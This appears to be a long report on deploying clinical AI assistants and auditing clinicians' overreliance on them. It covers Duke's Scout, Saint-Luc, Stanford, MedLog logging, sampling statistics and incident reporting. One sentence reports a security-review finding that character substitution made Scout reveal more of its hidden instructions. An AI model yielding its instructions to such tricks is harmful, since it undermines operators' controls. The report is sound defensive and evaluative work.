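| Wide release | From July 9, 2026 | 8,306 eligible accounts, after a course |

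From January to April 2026, Duke's information security office tested whether patient data could leave Duke or cross from one patient's record to another, and whether users could make Scout produce plainly harmful content. Its testers could not extract data across patients, but they found faults for the developers to fix. For example, substituting characters could make Scout reveal more of its hidden instructions than intended. The security office approved Scout on April 3, and Duke's compliance office and clinical algorithms committee did so on April 27. The security review did not assess whether Scout's answers were clinically correct, which the developers evaluated separately.

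The stages overlapped, and Yeh and colleagues defined them only afterwards. The limited launch began while the trial was still running, and new specialties joined during the security review. These checks therefore could not have protected the early users' patients from a fault, but they came before the largest step, when Duke expanded access to Scout to 8,306 accounts. Until then, 867 people had used it. Another 1,768 people tried it in the next 29 days, about 61 a day compared with 3 a day before.

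### Training as a condition of access

Duke gave clinicians access to Scout only after they completed an online course, which took about 11 minutes on average. By August 6, 2,671 people had finished the course, equivalent to 32% of the eligible accounts, and 78% of them had used Scout. Half of those users started within 1.7 days of finishing the course.

These figures show that a short compulsory course deters few clinicians. The course also gives a hospital a record that everyone with access has received the same instructions. But Yeh and colleagues did not test whether people who took the course checked Scout's answers, and they had no comparison group without the course. In the Pakistani trial, physicians still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training, so an 11-minute course is unlikely to prevent this.

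A hospital with a compulsory course could easily test whether practice in checking sources helps. It could randomly assign new users to the standard course or to one in which they must find an error in a sample summary by opening its sources. If the second group opened more citations and corrected more mistakes over the following months, the exercise would be worth the few extra minutes it takes.

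### Approval of reusable prompts

Scout's users can save a prompt and run it again on other patients. Duke calls a saved prompt a SmartTask. A good one can spare colleagues the work of writing their own, but a fault in a popular one repeats in every record where someone uses it. Duke therefore asks for more evidence as more people use a prompt:

| Stage | Users | What Duke requires |
|---|---|---|
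| Individual | 1 | The user checks the output every time |
| Trial | About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least 5 patient cases |
| Limited launch | About 6 to 20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, which also cover safety, plus teaching material and central review |
| Duke Approved | Everyone with that use for it | Continuing automated checks of facts and consistency, with major findings reported to the governance committee |

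By early August 2026, users had run 752 saved prompts 15,322 times. Two of those prompts had full approval, and individuals or small groups were still using the others. A prompt that one cardiologist uses doesn't need committee approval, so the low number isn't in itself a failure. But for nearly all saved prompts, safety depended on evaluation by small teams or on the user's own checks. Saved prompts accounted for only 19% of Scout's tasks, and the approval system doesn't cover the rest.

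The early thresholds are easy to pass. With five cases, a success rate above 85% requires all five to succeed, but a prompt that fails for one patient in five would still pass about 33% of the time. Thirty runs are much better at exposing a fault that common, but they would still have about a 21% chance of missing one that affects one patient in 20. Yeh and colleagues describe the thresholds as pragmatic and say nobody has independently validated them.

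The requirement that individuals check every output is the hardest to enforce, because people check less after a run of good outputs and no colleague is looking at the results. Duke could ask for a brief review after a set number of uses, even if the prompt still has only one user.

### Two defects found before the wide release

In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a Scout prompt for writing discharge summaries, which tell the next doctor what happened in hospital, found that the model sometimes misread doses described in sentences and added them up wrongly. For example, if a note said that a patient took 20 mg of a steroid each morning and then cut down to 10 mg, the summary might give the daily dose as 30 mg, which would look like ordinary arithmetic. According to Yeh and colleagues, only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake.

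The developers told Scout to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses. They added these instructions to the prompt under evaluation, then to the saved version, and by June to Scout's general instructions for all users. No faulty output from the evaluation entered a patient's chart, but hundreds of people were already using Scout for other tasks. Yeh and colleagues don't report whether anyone searched the earlier answers for the same mistake, and they say they could not compile a complete series of incidents.

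A citation would have done little to protect against this defect. It would have linked to a genuine note with the right doses in it, and a hurried reader could have seen both numbers and moved on. Citations help most when the source plainly contradicts the answer or doesn't mention the subject, and less when the answer is a wrong inference from the right passage.

The other defect could have led Scout to write an answer without evidence. Scout retrieves information through smaller programs called subagents. In May 2026, the developers found that a subagent could begin to return evidence and then fail, leaving Scout with none. Scout checked for evidence only once, after the subagent had finished, and could miss the failure. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer and added two automatic tests that run before every new version goes live.

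Testing and formal evaluation exposed these defects, and there is no sign that any clinician noticed either one during routine work. Because of the evidence fault, the developers also replaced informal reporting channels with a form inside Scout that alerts the technical team.

### The decline of voluntary feedback

Hospitals often rely on users to rate answers, which costs little and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Experience at a Belgian hospital suggests that ratings become scarce just as the tool reaches more patients. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel's *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* describes an assistant that the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels runs on its own servers. The assistant searches patients' records, local guidelines and medical literature, and lists its sources as links that open inside the EHR.

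Twenty-eight senior physicians tried the assistant for a month, and 18 of them used it daily. The hospital then opened it to physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it. Users rated 5.8% of the answers in the pilot and fewer than 1% after the wide release.

| Assistant | Period | Answers or interactions that users rated |
|---|---|---|
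| Saint-Luc | One-month pilot | 47 of 815 (5.8%) |
| Saint-Luc | Five months of hospital-wide use | 190 ratings (under 1%) |
| Scout | First three months of the limited launch | 277 of 6,641 (4.2%) |
| Probably ChatEHR | September 2025 to April 2026 | 1,196 of 74,729 (1.6%) |

The last row of the table comes from Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*. They don't name the assistant, but they work at Stanford, and their description fits ChatEHR. Shah and colleagues report that roughly 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback, but this is a share of people, so it can't be compared with the table's percentages.

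Griot and colleagues think the pilot's feedback rate was unusually high because the physicians had volunteered and knew that researchers were watching. A hospital that plans its monitoring around a pilot may therefore expect far more feedback than it will get. If a fault affects 1 answer in 1,000, about 20 of every 20,000 answers will be wrong. If users rate 1% of answers regardless of quality, there is an 82% chance that they will rate none of those 20. Users are more likely to rate an answer they know is bad, but that doesn't help with errors they don't notice.

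The ratings are also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. One Saint-Luc physician gave a thumbs-up to an answer that misreported an eye operation, and added a comment pointing out the mistake. Another gave a thumbs-down to an answer about anticoagulants because the details of a bleeding score were wrong, although the conclusion was correct. The most common reason physicians in the pilot gave for a negative rating was that the assistant had left something out (6 of 16). Claim-by-claim checking misses this type of error, so the two methods complement each other. No one rated the assistant's help with writing notes, even though its mistakes there could end up in the record.

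At Stanford, 73% of ratings of patient-history summaries were positive, while the automated check found at least two unsupported claims in half of all summaries. The two figures cover different sets of answers, and the check flags some true statements. Users may also have noticed errors and considered them unimportant, but the same pattern would appear if many users never looked for errors.

In the cardiology department studied by Unell and colleagues, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician described a patient timeline as "the worst example I've seen of false information being presented". Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians wanted more detail, while a general summary was enough for the nurse practitioners' work. The nurse practitioners might also have received better answers or caught fewer mistakes. The ratings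 alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the last involves overreliance.

Unell and colleagues used past ratings to train a model that predicts, before the assistant answers, whether the user will reject the answer. Given one query whose answer was rejected and one whose answer was accepted, the model assigned the first a higher risk about 72% of the time. They propose using it to trigger warnings or extra checks. At its most sensitive setting, the model caught 167 of 168 rejected answers but also flagged 248 of 259 accepted ones. Warnings would then appear on 97% of answers, which would be little different from a permanent disclaimer. At its least sensitive setting, it raised 3 false alarms but missed 146 of the 168 rejected answers.

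The model relies heavily on the user's department and profession. It performed almost as well without the text of the question, so it partly predicts which users tend to reject answers. If a hospital used it to decide where to show warnings, nurse practitioners in cardiology might see few of them because they seldom reject an answer. But if they seldom reject answers because they seldom check them, they are the users who most need the warnings.

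Griot and colleagues recommend reviewing a regular sample of conversations and using a second model to look for unsafe answers. Even a small random sample includes answers that users were happy with, and any errors they accepted would be among those. Saint-Luc can also catch some problems before they spread, because when it changes the underlying LLM, a group of experienced physicians tries the new version in practice and the hospital releases or rejects it based on their feedback.

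### Whether anyone measured checking

The Stanford, Duke and Saint-Luc teams counted users, questions and ratings, and two of them estimated how many errors the answers contained. None reported how often users checked answers or how many errors users caught. Each team evaluated a tool that it or its institution had built.

Scout would be the easiest place to start measuring verification, because users can check a claim by opening its citation. Its log entries contain the question, the answer, the citations Scout supplied, the response time and any feedback. Yeh and colleagues don't mention a record of which citations users opened. Duke may have one, since their data file had 214 columns, but they publish no figures from it. Griot and colleagues give no figures for clicks on Saint-Luc's source links either. Shah and colleagues warn that users may verify less as they get used to AI-written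 text, and recommend tracking how often users view source documents, but report no such data for ChatEHR. These counts would need careful interpretation, since a user can open a source without reading it or verify a claim elsewhere in the EHR.

Some of the measures in these reports could improve if users checked the assistants' output less, because skipping verification saves time and that time is counted as a benefit. Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR's chat window saves about $2.2 million a year, assuming that each question saves 10 minutes of searching. In Scout's trial, where the researchers asked participants to verify their work, the saving was 3.6 minutes per case. With that figure, the Stanford estimate would fall to about $0.8 million. The tasks differ, so neither estimate is reliable.

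Clinicians' agreement is a weak measure of quality for both sepsis alerts and ChatEHR's suggestions. Stanford also uses ChatEHR for fixed tasks, such as searching hospital records for patients who might benefit from hospice care. Clinicians' feedback on these suggestions was positive 81% of the time, and Shah and colleagues treat a clinician's agreement as a sign that the tool performed well. For infections after surgery, a trained reviewer decides whether the patient had one, which is a better test if the reviewer examines the record independently.

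Scout's trial came closest to measuring whether users checked its output. Participants had to decide when they were comfortable having their work reviewed for further action, and their instructions suggested first verifying it with the evidence cards or the EHR. Their submitted work was about as accurate as work done without Scout. Participants may have caught Scout's errors, or Scout may have made so few that checking hardly mattered, and the accuracy scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

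The researchers could investigate this further with material they probably still have. They ran an automated check on Scout's own output for all 70 patient cases and collected the answers participants submitted. A physician could list the errors in the output each participant saw and check which ones remained in the submitted answer. If 15 of 20 errors remained, participants would have caught a quarter of them. With so few errors the estimate would be imprecise, and the participants knew that someone would score their work, so clinicians on an ordinary shift might catch fewer.

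## What usage logs can and cannot show about overreliance

To count the AI errors that clinicians accept, a hospital needs a record of each output and of what the clinician did next. EHR audit logs record who did what in a patient's record and when, but *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) points out that they don't capture the use of AI models. For the woman with a bladder infection, an audit log could show that the physician signed an order for nitrofurantoin at 4:52 pm, but not that an AI had suggested the drug or whether the AI had received last week's kidney result.

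### What MedLog records

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a common format for recording this missing information. They modelled it on syslog, a protocol that computers and network devices use to send event records to a central log. Every time a person or program runs an AI model, MedLog creates a record with nine fields. The last column of the table applies these fields to the antibiotic example.

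| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time of the model call and an identifier for the event | 4:51 pm, event 20817 |
| Model | Model and version | Antibiotic assistant, version 3.2 |
| User | Person or program that ran the model | The physician |
| Target | Patient or other subject of the output | The 74-year-old woman |
| Inputs | Prompt and data, or pointers to them | Her age, symptoms and urine test |
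| Internal artifacts (optional) | Retrieved documents, reasoning, confidence scores | A guideline on bladder infections |
| Outputs | What the user received | "Nitrofurantoin", with two sentences of explanation |
| Outcomes | What the clinician did and what happened to the patient, where known | Order signed at 4:52 pm |
| Feedback | Ratings and comments | None |

The software builds each record in stages, so it can add an outcome weeks later. To audit overreliance, a hospital would also want the time the output appeared on the screen, the final text or order, and any judgement the clinician entered beforehand. MedLog records can include these, but the field descriptions don't specify a display time or a first judgement.

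### The four pilots

The current version of the paper reports four pilots.

| Place | What the AI does | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warns of circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warns of worsening tetanus, using a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Extracts information for reports on the quality of sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
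| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

In Bern, the log revealed a fault that could cause omission errors. Among patients who went into circulatory failure within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A clinician might take the low score as reassurance when the model lacked recent data, but the log doesn't show whether anyone did.

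Clinicians in Bern also seemed to check the alarms. They tested a patient's lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of comparison periods without an alarm. However, Noori and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician who had already noticed the patient getting worse would have ordered the test anyway. The pilot was part of a randomized trial in which intensive care units alternate between periods with and without alerts. If the hospital also ran the model in shadow mode during the periods without alerts, it could compare visible and hidden alarms, as Penda Health did.

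The Vietnamese pilot came closest to measuring reliance. For one patient, a clinician confirmed eight alerts as signs of the most severe grade of tetanus. The clinician dismissed or was unsure about five others that came in the six hours before the patient reached that grade, which suggests underreliance. But the clinician was not treating the patient, so the responses don't show how alerts affect care.

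In San Diego, the LLM's repeated answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time on average, which measures consistency, not accuracy. In the New York pilot, the predictions became less accurate during severe weather. None of the four studies measured how often clinicians accepted wrong advice.

MedLog still seems to be at an early stage. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026), a June summary from the Harvard group behind the project, cites the same four pilots, and Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification (0.0.1)* has a version number typical of a first draft. Employees of Epic and Microsoft co-wrote the paper, and support from those companies would make wider use easier.

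### Storage and privacy

Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog would use gigabytes to terabytes of storage a day at each hospital. A hospital can save space by storing pointers to patient data instead of copies, keeping full details for only some cases, and deleting details sooner, although the law may set a minimum retention period.

These savings can weaken an audit. A pointer to the woman's kidney result has to lead to the record as it stood when the AI ran. Otherwise, a reviewer might see a result that arrived a day later and unfairly blame the physician for ignoring it. Keeping details only for high-risk or unusual cases could also miss automation bias that develops over time in routine ones. A hospital could instead keep a short record of every output and full details for a random sample.

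The records also contain identifiable patient data and information about clinicians' behaviour. Noori and colleagues recommend protecting them with the same safeguards as EHR data, including encryption and strict limits on access. Hospital logs would not cover a clinician's use of a chatbot on a personal phone.

### Five signals and their innocent explanations

With a sufficiently detailed log, an auditor can calculate five signals of possible overreliance.

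| Signal | Calculation | Suspicious pattern | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted outputs divided by all outputs shown | Close to 100% | The tool is almost always right |
| Time to acceptance | Time of acceptance minus time of display | A few seconds for a long output | The clinician had already reached the same conclusion |
| Amount of editing | Words changed divided by words in the final text | No changes | The draft was good |
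| Source opened | Whether the user opened the cited evidence | Never | The clinician had just read the same result elsewhere |
| Change from first judgement | First answer compared with final answer | A switch whenever the AI disagrees | The AI was right each time |

A short viewing time in the logs can be misleading if clinicians check the AI's output elsewhere. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, at two Chinese hospitals. Physicians spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, but then talked to the patient for about three minutes, during which they could check the report's content. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who used an LLM's draft wrote their replies faster but took longer between reading the message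 and acting on it. An auditor who looked only at writing time might wrongly conclude they had rushed.

If clinicians don't record a first judgement, researchers can compare cases with and without AI. Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could distinguish physicians' notes on patients who had used the chatbot PreA from notes on patients who hadn't. The classifier performed about as well as chance, which they call compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. The result counts against wholesale copying. But the classifier could not detect copying where the chatbot and the physician would have reached the same diagnosis anyway, and a few accepted errors among hundreds of notes would hardly help it tell the groups apart.

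### What editing measures

The amount of editing is easy to calculate and varies widely among physicians. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. They left 14.9% of 960 drafts unedited. The average share of words a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

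The physician who changed 1.9% may have been careless, or may have had simpler visits and no strong views on style. Heavy editing can also have different causes. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts can make physicians edit more. In Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues' *Editing with AI* (2025), nine ophthalmologists answered questions about cataract surgery, and much of their editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations.

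Clinicians also add facts that the AI never had. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,000 visits documented with a commercial AI scribe and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the AI's inputs didn't support. For example, a physician might add a test result that nobody mentioned aloud. Such an edit shows that the physician paid attention to the note, but not that they checked what the AI wrote.

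Edits don't necessarily improve care either. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewed notes and messages that an AI had written after simulated consultations. An independent panel found no significant improvement in the quality of diagnoses or management plans after the physicians' edits.

A more useful measure is the number of AI errors that clinicians corrected. Jeong and colleagues classify edits by whether they change clinical content and whether the AI's inputs support the change. For example, a physician corrects an error by changing 100 mg in the draft to the 10 mg mentioned in the recording. This count still leaves out the errors that nobody caught.

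### When unedited text is evidence of overreliance

An auditor can learn much more from an unchanged passage once a reviewer has found an error in the draft. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked with this draft removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to estimate a rate, but this is the right kind of measurement.

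The same audit found six omissions. When the physicians wrote the notes for those cases without AI, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. An auditor who counted every uncorrected omission as overreliance would blame the AI for some omissions that physicians would have made anyway.

Stanford has data for a much larger test. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected 146,681 sets of a patient's message, the LLM's draft and the clinician's reply for *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. A physician reviewed 100 of the drafts and found errors in 57. The researchers deliberately included many drafts that their software had flagged, so 57% isn't the overall error rate. For each of the 57, an auditor could check whether the error was still in the reply the clinician sent.

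### Two clinicians with the same acceptance rate

Suppose two clinicians each receive 1,000 outputs, of which 80 are wrong, and each accepts 900. Clinician A rejects 100 outputs at random, while Clinician B rejects all 80 wrong outputs and 20 right ones.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 828 | 900 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 72 | 0 |
| Right outputs rejected | 92 | 20 |
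| Wrong outputs rejected | 8 | 80 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted | 90% | 0% |

The acceptance rates are identical, but checking even a small sample of accepted outputs for correctness can reveal a difference this large. A reviewer who checked 50 of Clinician A's accepted outputs would expect to find about four errors, and would have about a 1.5% chance of finding none.

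To estimate a clinician's overreliance rate, the share of wrong outputs the clinician accepted, a reviewer needs to sample both accepted and rejected outputs. Suppose the reviewer judges 150 accepted and 50 rejected outputs from each of two clinicians. Clinician A accepted 900 of 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer finds about 12 wrong outputs in the accepted sample and 4 in the rejected sample. Scaled up to all 1,000 outputs, that is about 72 wrong outputs accepted and 8 rejected, for an estimated overreliance rate of 90%. For Clinician B, the reviewer finds no wrong outputs in the accepted sample and about 40 in the rejected sample, so the estimated rate is 0%.

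### How many cases to review

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that there are none. If a share *p* of cases contain an accepted error, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the limit is approximately

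*p* = 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. When no errors are found, the limit is near 10% for 30 cases, 3% for 100, and 1% for 300. For Clinician B, no errors among 150 accepted outputs gives a limit of 2%, so as many as 18 of the 900 could still be wrong.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they miss half, finding no errors in a sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of about 2%. A hospital that accepts 100,000 outputs a year could then be accepting about 2,000 errors a year, even though its audit found none.

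Reviewers may also learn little from a clean sample about how carefully clinicians check. If a tool is wrong 8% of the time, 300 outputs contain about 24 wrong ones. If clinicians rejected all 24, the upper limit on the share of wrong outputs they accept would be about 12%. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, the sample contains about three wrong outputs, and if clinicians rejected all three, the limit would be about 63%. Overreliance is therefore harder to measure as a tool improves. At the 1% error rate, reviewers would have to judge about 30,000 outputs to see how clinicians handled 300 errors.

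### An audit procedure

A hospital could carry out an audit in the following steps:

1. Before looking at any results, define a wrong output, an accepted output and a serious error, and decide what result would lead the hospital to change or suspend the tool.
2. Draw random samples of outputs that clinicians accepted unchanged, edited and rejected. Draw a separate sample of suspicious cases, such as long outputs accepted within seconds, and keep it out of the rate calculations.
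3. Reconstruct the patient's record as it stood when the clinician saw the output.
4. Ask a reviewer to write a plan from that record, then judge the AI's output without seeing what the clinician did. Have a second reviewer judge some of the same cases to measure how often they disagree.
5. Compare the judgements with the clinicians' final decisions, and scale up the results from each random sample to estimate overreliance and underreliance.
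6. If an accepted error could still harm a patient, tell the clinician responsible for that patient immediately.
7. Look for causes in the tool and the workflow first, then give clinicians feedback with examples.
8. Repeat the audit regularly, and after any change to the model, the screen or the data.

Changes to the data are easy to overlook. Noori and colleagues describe how Clalit Health Services, in Israel, switched to a new kit for one blood test in March 2023. A few months later, its monitoring system detected the resulting shift in an input to its AI model. Such an alarm could trigger an extra audit.

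The Davis pilot shows that quick reviews are feasible but hard to sustain. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to rate 20 drafts from their own visits. The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, but the median physician rated only 11 drafts. Of the 356 rated drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. The ratings cover only the drafts, so an auditor would have to check the signed notes to see whether the errors remained. Unlike outside reviewers, the physicians knew what had happened in the visit, but a physician who overlooks an error when signing a note may also overlook it when rating the draft.

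Software can help with the review, but it is weakest at detecting omissions, which affected 18% of the drafts at Davis, more than any other type of error. In *One note in three* (2026), LLMs separating faulty notes from clean ones scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing content, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Checking a summary claim by claim has the same weakness. For messages, Chen and colleagues' best automated checker assigned exactly the same errors as the physician in only 50 of 100 drafts. A hospital could use such software to find extra cases for review, but people should judge the random sample.

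### Planted test cases

A hospital could measure overreliance by inserting a few wrong outputs and counting how many of them clinicians accept. A hospital with 50,000 outputs a year could plant one in every 500, for a total of 100 tests. If clinicians accepted 30 of the wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the overreliance rate would be roughly 22% to 40%. Without planted errors, reviewers would have to judge about 10,000 outputs to find 100 errors made by a tool that is wrong 1% of the time.

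These tests are risky because a physician might act on the planted advice and injure a patient. The software could reveal the test and block the order when the physician tries to sign it, but the block might fail, or the physician might already have given a nurse a verbal instruction. Hospitals can contain tests more easily in work they can hold back, such as replies to fictional patients' messages. For urgent treatment advice, a simulated session is safer, though clinicians who know they are in a simulation may check more carefully than usual.

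Planted errors could also make clinicians distrust correct advice. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, planting an error in one of every 500 outputs would raise its apparent error rate to only about 1.2%, but a clinician embarrassed by a test might lose more trust than that small increase warrants. The hospital should therefore track whether clinicians start rejecting more correct outputs.

Some staff will see secret tests as entrapment. A hospital can address this by announcing the programme without revealing which outputs are tests. The announcement may make clinicians more careful, which is good for patients, but the measured rate would then no longer reflect how they behave without testing. The tests also need to be realistic, since an absurd dose would be too easy to spot. Auditors could reuse errors that the tool made in earlier cases, with the patients' details changed.

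### Surveillance of staff and gaming of targets

A log used to find accepted errors can also be used to identify the clinicians who accepted them. Noori and colleagues expect concerns about professional autonomy, and recommend both presenting MedLog as a learning tool and giving clinicians strong representation on its governing bodies. These steps are unlikely to reassure staff if managers can still use the records in disciplinary cases. Clinicians who feel watched may reject good advice to appear careful, or switch to chatbots on their own phones, where the hospital can't see the errors or whether anyone checked for them.

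A reasonable compromise is to let a small, clinician-led group see the names in audit results and offer coaching, while managers see only totals. If the hospital removed names from all results, nobody could help a clinician who accepts most wrong outputs. The hospital should state in advance when the group must tell managers about a danger to patients.

Small samples make individual rankings especially unfair. Suppose 20 clinicians are equally careful, 8% of each one's accepted outputs are wrong, and a reviewer judges ten accepted outputs from each. On average, about nine clinicians would have no errors and one would have three or more, by chance. A manager might mistake this for a difference in care, praising the clinicians with no errors and retraining the one with the most. Reviewers would need far more cases before drawing conclusions about one person.

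Clinicians can also game every signal in the log once it becomes a target. They can leave a window open to lengthen the review time, change a few words to show editing, or click on a source without reading it. If a hospital flagged acceptance rates above 90%, Clinician A's random rejections would pass. Clinicians can similarly lower the left-in-red rate at Penda Health's clinics by following wrong alerts.

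Noori and colleagues cite Goodhart's law as a risk for MedLog and recommend specifying the analysis in advance. A hospital can also use the signals only to choose cases for review and base its conclusions on the random sample that reviewers have judged. That sample is harder to game because clinicians can't predict which cases will be drawn. They could still write notes that make a poor decision look reasonable, so reviewers also need evidence from outside the notes, as in the Nigerian study.

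## Reporting incidents in which AI advice was wrongly accepted

Incident reports can reveal problems that auditors didn't think to look for, but only if staff connect them with the AI. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals and clinics, nobody seems to have filed a report linking a problem to AI.

The VA gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work with patient information. A clinician pastes in a patient's details with an instruction and can copy the answer into the EHR. In a January memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the VA Office of Inspector General reported that the VA's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The officials who introduced the tools had not coordinated with the VA's National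 Center for Patient Safety. According to Task & Purpose, the two-page memorandum described no specific case of a patient at risk.

The inspectors' final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026), suggests why cases would be hard to find. The inspectors searched the VA's incident reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for mentions of AI and found none. The system had no AI category, and the VA could not tell which records staff had written with AI.

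Staff were using the tools for clinical work. Of 135 prompts they had shared in one application, 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes or summarising care. The inspectors cite a study in which AI-written clinical documentation had a hallucination rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If the 1.5% is a rate per sentence, 1,000 notes of 20 sentences would contain about 130 hallucinations that could affect diagnosis or treatment. The VA's tools may do better or worse, and clinicians probably corrected some errors, but there was very probably something to report.

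VA leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed the user's responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool writes new text rather than finding existing pages. The VA was also piloting an AI scribe, which it classed as "high-impact" and therefore had to test before use and monitor afterwards. It had not classed the chat tools as high-impact, although staff used them for similar work.

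After the memorandum, the VA gave the safety center a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI. The center plans to add an AI category to the reporting system, which the VA shares with the Department of Defense, and to teach staff to recognise and report AI-related events. It had requested the category in 2025 but received no decision. The VA also promised rules on clinical use of the chat tools and quality checks on the tools, with a target date of April 2027.

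### Where a wrong dose can drop out

Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* of wrong advice that could easily go unreported. A 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a new primary care physician to refill her methotrexate. Patients with this disease take the drug once a week, and daily doses can be fatal. Her outside records give the dose, 10 mg, but not how often she takes it, and her pill bottle is labeled "daily". The LLM, Claude Opus 4.7, had instructions to point out important missing information but recommended 10 mg daily with routine monitoring.

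Suppose the physician in the example accepts the recommendation and signs the order, the pharmacy fills it, and two weeks later the woman arrives at an emergency department with mouth sores and low blood counts. Six things must then happen before a safety team learns that the physician accepted wrong AI advice.

| Step | How the case can drop out |
|---|---|
| A doctor suspects methotrexate | The doctor blames an infection |
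| Someone notices the daily schedule | The order and the pill bottle agree, so nobody questions them |
| That person files a report | They work at another hospital, have no time or don't want to accuse a colleague |
| The reporter learns that AI suggested the dose | The order carries only the physician's name |
| The report records the AI's role | The form has no field for it, so the reporter selects "wrong frequency" |
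| A reviewer finds the AI's output and sees that the physician followed it | The log is missing, or the review stops at the mislabelled bottle |

The prescribing physician thought the advice was right, so is unlikely to report it. An error caught early may also go unreported. If the pharmacist phones and the physician changes the order to once a week, both may regard the call as ordinary work.

If each step succeeded half the time, independently of the others, only one case in 64 would reach the safety team as an AI incident. By the rule of three, finding no reports is compatible with an expected number of reports of up to about three. There could then have been up to about 190 cases if one in 64 reached the team, or 3,000 if only one in 1,000 did.

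A hospital can estimate its reporting rate by taking the accepted errors from a log audit and checking how many of them staff also reported. If the audit found 40 accepted errors and staff had reported one of them, the estimated rate would be 2.5%.

An AI category on the incident form lets staff record that AI was involved and may prompt them to consider whether it was. MedStar Health, a US hospital group, lets staff mark a possible AI problem in its reporting system. Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors center, calls this "a weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), because staff may blame a problem on something other than the AI. He also describes simulations in which 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient, and so could not have reported it on any form.

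### What the existing databases contain

Recent analyses of the main federal database of device problems and of Pennsylvania's patient safety database don't show how often users accepted wrong AI advice. The federal database, MAUDE, holds reports to the FDA about malfunctions, injuries and deaths involving medical devices. Manufacturers must file some of these reports by law. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Of these reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths, and neither death report indicated that the device was responsible. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports.

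Babic and colleagues could not count cases of overreliance because MAUDE doesn't track how human factors contribute to problems with AI devices. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. From the descriptions, the researchers found that many supposed malfunctions were mistakes by users or technicians, such as using an expired test strip.

MAUDE also does not cover some errors that clinicians accept. If a device estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may have worked as designed. A physician who treated that estimate as a diagnosis would have relied on it too much, but there would be no malfunction to report. Many AI tools for documentation fall outside the FDA's authority.

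More recent figures have the same gap. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) gives a count of at least 1,401 reports to the FDA from 2021 to October 2025 about devices that use AI. One of these devices is TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* says the FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before its maker added AI, and has received at least 100 since.

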